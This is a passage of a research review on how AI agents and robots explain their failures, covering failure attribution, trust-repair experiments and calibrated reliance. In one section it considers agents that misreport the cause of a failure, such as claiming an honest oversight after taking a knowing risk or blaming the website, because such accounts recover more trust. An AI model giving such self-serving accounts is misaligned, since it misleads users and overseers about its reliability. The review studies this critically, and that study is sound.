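Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing with Insights* that a failure can start at one step, become visible at another and have its outcome settled at a third. The Who&When benchmark usually labels the step where the failure starts. Their system looks for the error that best explains the outcome, so it often chose a later step in the same chain of events, which the benchmark counted as wrong.

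Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, one told another to click on a button that did not exist, and the second clicked on something unrelated without reporting the problem. In seven, they found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5's answer matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Low scores on this benchmark are therefore partly due to the labels, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that systems name a set of plausible causes instead of one.

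Replay has trouble with the opposite case, in which a run has two independent faults. Suppose the train agent chooses Saturday and the saved card has also expired. If only the date is corrected, the payment still fails, and if only the card is replaced, the user gets a ticket for the wrong day. Neither correction alone makes the run succeed, so the test would count neither fault as a cause, although the user has to fix both. A failure may also have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many actions that were each reasonable.

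When several causes are true, the most useful one depends on who reads the message. If an agent issues the wrong refund, a shop employee needs to know that the amount was wrong and what it should have been. The agent's developer needs to know that the agent never opened the refund policy, so that they can keep it from making the same mistake with the next customer.

### What to say when the cause is uncertain

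Some systems already record when the cause of a failure is uncertain. *CARE* (2026) describes a company's customer-service agent that learns from its failures. Before the developers change anything, the system replays the failure where possible, varying the model, its instructions and its tools separately. If this does not isolate the cause, the system keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown", so that the model doesn't learn to work around a broken tool. *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer geographical questions, instead has a model pick the most plausible cause, mark it as low-confidence and state that the evidence is insufficient.

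Both labels are for people who build or evaluate agents, but a notification to a user could make the same distinction. The agent would first report what it observed, which is much less likely to be wrong than a cause, and then word the cause according to the evidence:

| Evidence | Possible message |
|---|---|
| The payment service replied that the card had expired | Payment failed because the saved card has expired. |
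| The payment service refused the card without a reason | The payment service refused the card and gave no reason. The card may have expired or the bank may have blocked it. Check the expiry date first. |
| The page stopped responding after the payment form | The page froze after the payment form, and the cause is unknown. Check whether the bank has taken the money before trying again. |

The second message gives two possible causes and a quick way to tell them apart, so a user who finds the card is still valid knows to call the bank. It resembles the short lists of reasons that worked best for operators of unmanned vehicles in the study by Chiyah Garcia and colleagues. The third message gives no cause, but it may prevent the most expensive mistake, paying twice.

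## Trust after an explained failure

An agent can admit a failure even when it can't identify the cause. *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026) tested how such an admission affects trust. People built LEGO cars with guidance from a language-model chat assistant that made mistakes. The study compared an assistant that made no attempt to repair trust with one that told people about its mistakes, either early or late.

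People trusted the assistant significantly more when it communicated its mistakes. Early admissions tended to work better than late ones, but Klein and colleagues conclude that admitting mistakes is important whatever the timing. They also consider it important for calibrating trust, which means matching trust to what the assistant can do. Higher trust alone doesn't show better calibration, because the assistant may not have deserved the increase.

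### What an admission is worth

Admitting mistakes can justify some extra trust in an assistant. Suppose an assistant helping someone build cars gets 20 of 100 steps wrong. If it never admits a mistake, every step has a 20% chance of being wrong as far as the builder can tell. If it admits 15 of the 20 mistakes and raises no false alarms, 85 steps remain unflagged, and only five of those (6%) are wrong. The builder can rely more on the unflagged steps, even though the assistant is no better at building cars.

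But if the assistant admits only two of its 20 mistakes, 18 of the other 98 steps (18%) are still wrong, so the builder should be almost as careful as before. A builder who has heard one or two admissions can't tell which of these assistants they have, and might give both the same high rating on a questionnaire. To show that trust is calibrated, an experiment would have to check whether builders relied on the correct steps and caught the wrong ones.

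People also seem to prefer robots that show awareness of their failures. In *Oops, I Did It Again* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people worked with a robot on a physical task. They rated it higher when it showed partial or full awareness than when it showed none, particularly after grasping and planning failures. Ratings fell less when the robot repeated one kind of failure than when it failed in different ways. That could be sensible, since a predictable failure is easier to plan around.

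The evidence on timing is mixed. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) found that delayed attempts to repair trust worked better than early ones, the opposite of the tendency in the LEGO experiment. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair trust after its mistake instead of during it. In LEGO building, an early admission also has a practical benefit, because the builder has fewer bricks to take apart.

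### Reasons that make the same action look better

In most of these comparisons, people judged an agent that admitted a failure against one that did not. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) also varied how much the robot explained. They had 162 people read about a household robot that could not do what its user had asked. In one scenario, the user wants the groceries on the kitchen counter, but another member of the household is painting the counter and has told the robot to keep off it. The robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table instead.

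Each participant read one of six scenarios in four versions, in random order, and answered 12 questions about trust after each.

| What the robot did | What it explained | Responses that called the action appropriate | Responses that called the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Found an alternative | The type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Found the same alternative | The reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
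| Found the same alternative | The reasons for the conflict and for the alternative | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Trust was significantly higher when the robot gave reasons than when it named only the type of conflict. The robot did the same thing in both cases, so the comparison is fair. But in the version without an explanation, the robot also did nothing, so the low trust scores there could reflect the lack of an explanation, the lack of groceries or both.

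The share of responses that approved of the robot's action was 29 percentage points higher with full reasons than with the type of conflict alone. Some of this difference is surely justified, because groceries on the wrong surface look like a mistake until the user learns about the wet paint. One participant who had read only that the request conflicted with existing rules reasonably asked "what rules?" and "Why?"

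This effect would be harmful if good reasons made people accept bad actions. In another scenario, the user asks the robot to walk the dogs, but it can't, so it lets them out the back door. Across the three versions with an explanation, 65% of participants considered this inappropriate, compared with 11% in the groceries scenario, so explanations did not make people accept everything. But these figures combine the vague explanation with the detailed ones, so we can't tell from them whether reasons made letting the dogs out more acceptable.

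Lee and colleagues then had 24 people talk to a physical robot about similar situations. One version had an alternative action without an explanation, a combination missing from the online study. However, the researchers used the sessions for interviews and did not compare trust scores. Five of the eight people who faced a safety risk thought the robot should not try to solve the problem itself. One said, "I just want the robot to stop before something bad happens."

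The online study may also exaggerate the effect of giving reasons. Everyone read the same story four times, so those who got the vague explanation after a detailed one knew what it left out. Someone who receives a single notification can't make that comparison. Participants also didn't have to decide whether to leave the robot unsupervised with the groceries again.

### Early warnings and later explanations

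In their experiment with the screw-picking robot, LeMasurier and colleagues measured trust with four questions about predictability, reliability, competence and overall trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 3.66 after a bare status message, 4.08 after a message that named the failed action and 4.47 after a warning that named the violated assumption. All three differences were significant. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the warning, 49 preferred the message that named the failed action and 7 preferred the bare status message.

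As with the accuracy of people's answers, some of the warning's advantage could be due to its earlier timing. A robot that notices an empty bin before it reaches for a screw also wastes less time than one that tries and fails, and a user might reasonably trust it more for that.

The rise from 3.66 to 4.08 is harder to justify. Both robots reported failures only after they happened, and when the bin was empty, the message about the failed action led about half of its readers to the wrong cause. People also rated the timing of this message as more appropriate than that of the bare status (4.35 compared with 3.76), although both robots reported failures at the same point. LeMasurier and colleagues suggest that people expect a message with little detail to arrive sooner. Another possibility is that people who like a message rate everything about the robot more highly, including its reliability.

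The researchers recommend early warnings as a way to increase the adoption of robots, which is a different aim from calibrated trust. Their experiment could not have tested whether warnings help calibrate trust, because every robot failed in every video. If people had also watched a robot that usually succeeded, the researchers could have seen whether warnings helped them distinguish it from one that usually failed.

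### Ratings don't depend on whether the reason is true

The stated cause of a failure can change trust even when the failure is the same. In Kox (2025), people took part in a simulated military mission with a partner that led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation repaired people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the second repaired only their view of its ability.

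A person should care whether a partner took a risk knowingly or by oversight, since one that knowingly risks their life may do so again. But they have to rely on the partner's own account of which it was. An agent that took a risky shortcut and claimed an honest oversight would probably recover more trust than one that told the truth. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors and the least effective attributed the failure to a lack of integrity. A company that chose its agent's messages by their effect on trust ratings might therefore end up with an agent that blames its failures on external factors, such as the website.

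In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared three kinds of apology from a chatbot that had made a mistake and then corrected it. They generally preferred apologies with an explanation to routine or empathic ones, but they preferred empathic apologies after a biased answer and had no clear preference after the chatbot had made something up. These preferences don't show whether people would have believed the chatbot's next answer, or whether they should have believed it.

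Trust ratings can also miss changes in behaviour. TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair* summarizes an experiment in which Konopka and Wiesche tested several responses to a chatbot's failure with 261 people. Apologies and follow-up questions restored trust ratings about as well as explanations, but TU Dortmund reports that explanations led to significantly more continued use. Whether continued use is good for users depends on how often the chatbot is right afterwards.

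### Fluent explanations for wrong answers

In the experiments so far, people knew or soon learned that something had gone wrong. But an agent that hasn't detected its mistake will give reasons for its wrong answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied this with visual puzzles in which people chose the missing piece of a grid of shapes from eight options. An AI model suggested an answer to each of ten puzzles, and four of its answers were wrong.

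One group saw only the suggestion. Others also saw a language model's written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the suggestion, or the estimated probability that each option was right. People who saw the explanation caught 16.2% of the wrong suggestions, while the 20 people who saw the probabilities caught 37.5% (30 of 80).

The difference across the four groups was not quite significant (p = .055), although it looks large. A more basic problem is that the written explanations and their suggestions came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whereas the probabilities came from DCNet, a network designed for such puzzles. The researchers also selected each group's puzzles separately so that every group saw six correct and four wrong suggestions. The two groups therefore judged different mistakes on different puzzles, and DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

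An earlier version of the paper presented the results as a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations increase people's confidence and reliance but don't improve their decisions, and sometimes make them worse. The August 2026 revision makes the weaker claim that no added form of help was significantly better than the suggestion alone on the visual puzzles, and that the best form depends on the task. In a separate study of these puzzles, explanations made people more confident but not more accurate, which gives some support to the earlier claim about confidence.

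The third study explains much of the revised conclusion. It used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with suggestions and explanations from ChatGPT-5. Here explanations did better than probabilities:

| Task | Errors caught with a written explanation | Errors caught with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 16.2% | 37.5% |
| LSAT questions | 47.5% | 35.0% |

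People who saw the model's explanations were also significantly more accurate on the LSAT questions than any other group (p < .001), and they were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal problems. A reader can check each step of an argument against the text, but has to turn a description of shapes back into a picture.

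An agent's stated confidence helps a user only if it is lower when the agent is wrong. On LSAT questions, the model usually gave its chosen answer a very high probability whether that answer was right or wrong, so the probability was little use as a warning. In the visual puzzles, the probabilities varied more and followed accuracy more closely.

Trust ratings on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups. An experimenter who had asked only about trust would have concluded that the kind of help people received made no difference.

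### A faulty robot that people learned when to follow

Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, varied the robot's explanations and reliability, and recorded what people did. In their online simulation, a person and a robot search eight buildings per mission. The robot scans each building first and declares it safe or dangerous. The person then decides whether to put on protective gear, which takes time. If the person enters a dangerous building without the gear, they die and the team has to start again.

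Half of the robots were always right about whether a building was safe. The others had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so they sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. These robots were wrong about one time in six. Some robots gave only their assessment, some added how confident they were ("78% confident"), and some added what their camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected. The analysis covers 140 people, with 18 to 31 for each of the six combinations of reliability and message type. Each person completed three missions with the same robot.

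| Robot | Message | Trust (1–7) | Followed the robot | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Assessment only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% |
| Faulty | With confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% |
| Faulty | With observations | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Always right | Assessment only | 6.39 | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Always right | With confidence | 6.18 | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| Always right | With observations | 6.57 | 93.0% | 93.0% |

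Going by the trust ratings alone, the explanations worsened calibration. Without them, people trusted the faulty robot about two points less than the perfect one. When the robots stated their confidence, the gap was only 0.03 points. People also followed a larger share of the faulty robot's assessments when it gave explanations, but the difference was not significant, so this measure is also inconclusive.

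The decisions point the other way. Among people with the faulty robot, those who received either kind of explanation made significantly more correct decisions. From the published averages, we can estimate how often they followed the robot when it was wrong. Let *e* be the share of wrong assessments, *f* the share of right assessments that people followed, and *g* the share of wrong ones that they followed. Then

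followed = (1 − *e*)*f* + *eg*

correct = (1 − *e*)*f* + *e*(1 − *g*).

Subtracting the first from the second gives correct − followed = *e*(1 − 2*g*), so

*g* = ½ [1 − (correct − followed) / *e*].

For people who saw the faulty robot's confidence, the difference is 0.919 − 0.846 = 0.073. With *e* = 1/6, *g* is about 0.28, and either of the first two equations then gives *f*.

| Faulty robot's message | Overreliance (followed when wrong) | Needless intervention (overruled when right) |
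|---|---|---|
| Assessment only | 57% | 22% |
| With confidence | 28% | 4% |
| With observations | 34% | 9% |

People followed the robot more often overall because they overruled it less often when it was right, even though they also caught more of its errors. These estimates are rough because they assume that each group met the same share of wrong assessments, and people who died and started over may have met a different share.

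This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that an explanation can improve reliance, not just raise trust. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. A questionnaire about the robot's ability can't distinguish between believing that the robot is usually right and being able to tell when it is wrong.

The explanations worked because they were informative. Only the camera was faulty, so when it missed a gunman, the other sensors' readings could conflict with the camera's, which lowered the robot's confidence. A person could also hear that the camera had found nothing but the microphone had picked up an unfriendly conversation, and put on the gear. If the robot's confidence had stayed high when it was wrong, as ChatGPT-5's usually did on the LSAT questions, more people might have died.

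Confidence figures also gave people a false sense of understanding. Those who saw the faulty robot's confidence rated their understanding of its decisions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for those who saw only its assessments. But nobody could have learned from a percentage how the robot decides or that its camera needed repair. People might have learned about the camera from the robot's observations, but the researchers did not test whether they did.

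The study still differs from a test of failure messages because the robot explained each assessment before the person acted on it, rather than explaining a failure afterwards. The robot's explanations also all reported its actual confidence or sensor readings, so the study can't show what happens when an agent gives a false reason.

### What a test of calibrated trust must contain

An experiment could start with one visible failure that has two possible causes. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a train on 12 March, written 12/3, and the agent reports that it found no tickets. One version of the agent is reliable, but the railway's website was briefly down. The other version confuses the day with the month, so it searched for 3 December, for which tickets are not yet on sale.

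An action report would be the same for both agents: "Searched for the 8:10 to London. No tickets found." A true diagnosis would tell people which agent they have. For a false diagnosis, the researchers could swap the explanations, so that the unreliable agent reports a website fault and the reliable one reports mixing up the date. Two agents and three types of message give six groups. Each explanation has the same wording whether it is true or false, so people can't respond differently just because one message is longer or more polite.

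Participants would then give the agent a series of more bookings. For each one, they could accept the result or spend time checking it, and they would lose money for every wrong ticket they accepted. The agent that swaps days and months fails only when the swap gives a different valid date, so it gets days after the 12th and dates such as 4 April (4/4) right. That leaves 132 of the 365 days in a year, or 36%. Someone who understands the fault can check dates from the 1st to the 12th of each month and accept the rest.

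The table shows invented results for the share of later bookings that people accept without checking. In each cell, the first figure is for days 1 to 12 of the month and the second is for day 13 onward.

| Message and response | Reliable agent | Agent that swaps day and month |
|---|---|---|
| Action report | 70% / 70% | 70% / 70% |
| True diagnosis that only raises trust | 85% / 85% | 85% / 85% |
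| True diagnosis that people use | 90% / 90% | 10% / 90% |
| False diagnosis that people believe | 10% / 90% | 90% / 90% |

With only the reliable agent and true diagnoses, the second and third rows would look almost the same, and both would seem successful. They differ with the unreliable agent, because a diagnosis that only raises trust leads people to accept more wrong tickets, while one they understand leads them to check the right bookings. The false diagnoses show how much damage a believable but wrong reason does. If true and false diagnoses had the same effect on every kind of booking, people would be responding to being given a reason, regardless of its content.

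The researchers should still collect trust ratings before the failure, after it, and after the message. Otherwise they can't tell whether a message restored lost trust or raised it above its starting level. *When Robots Say No* cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which no repair strategy fully restored trust after a robot repeatedly violated it. Comparing the ratings with the choices would also show when they conflict, as they did for the robot with the faulty camera.

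Such an experiment needs many people because it tests whether a message changes reliance more for one agent than for the other. If individual acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the 95% interval for the difference between those two changes would extend about 22 points either way with 20 people per group, and about 10 points with 100 per group, or 600 people in all. The large effects in the table would be detectable even with 20 per group, but most effects in the experiments on real failure messages have been much less clear-cut.
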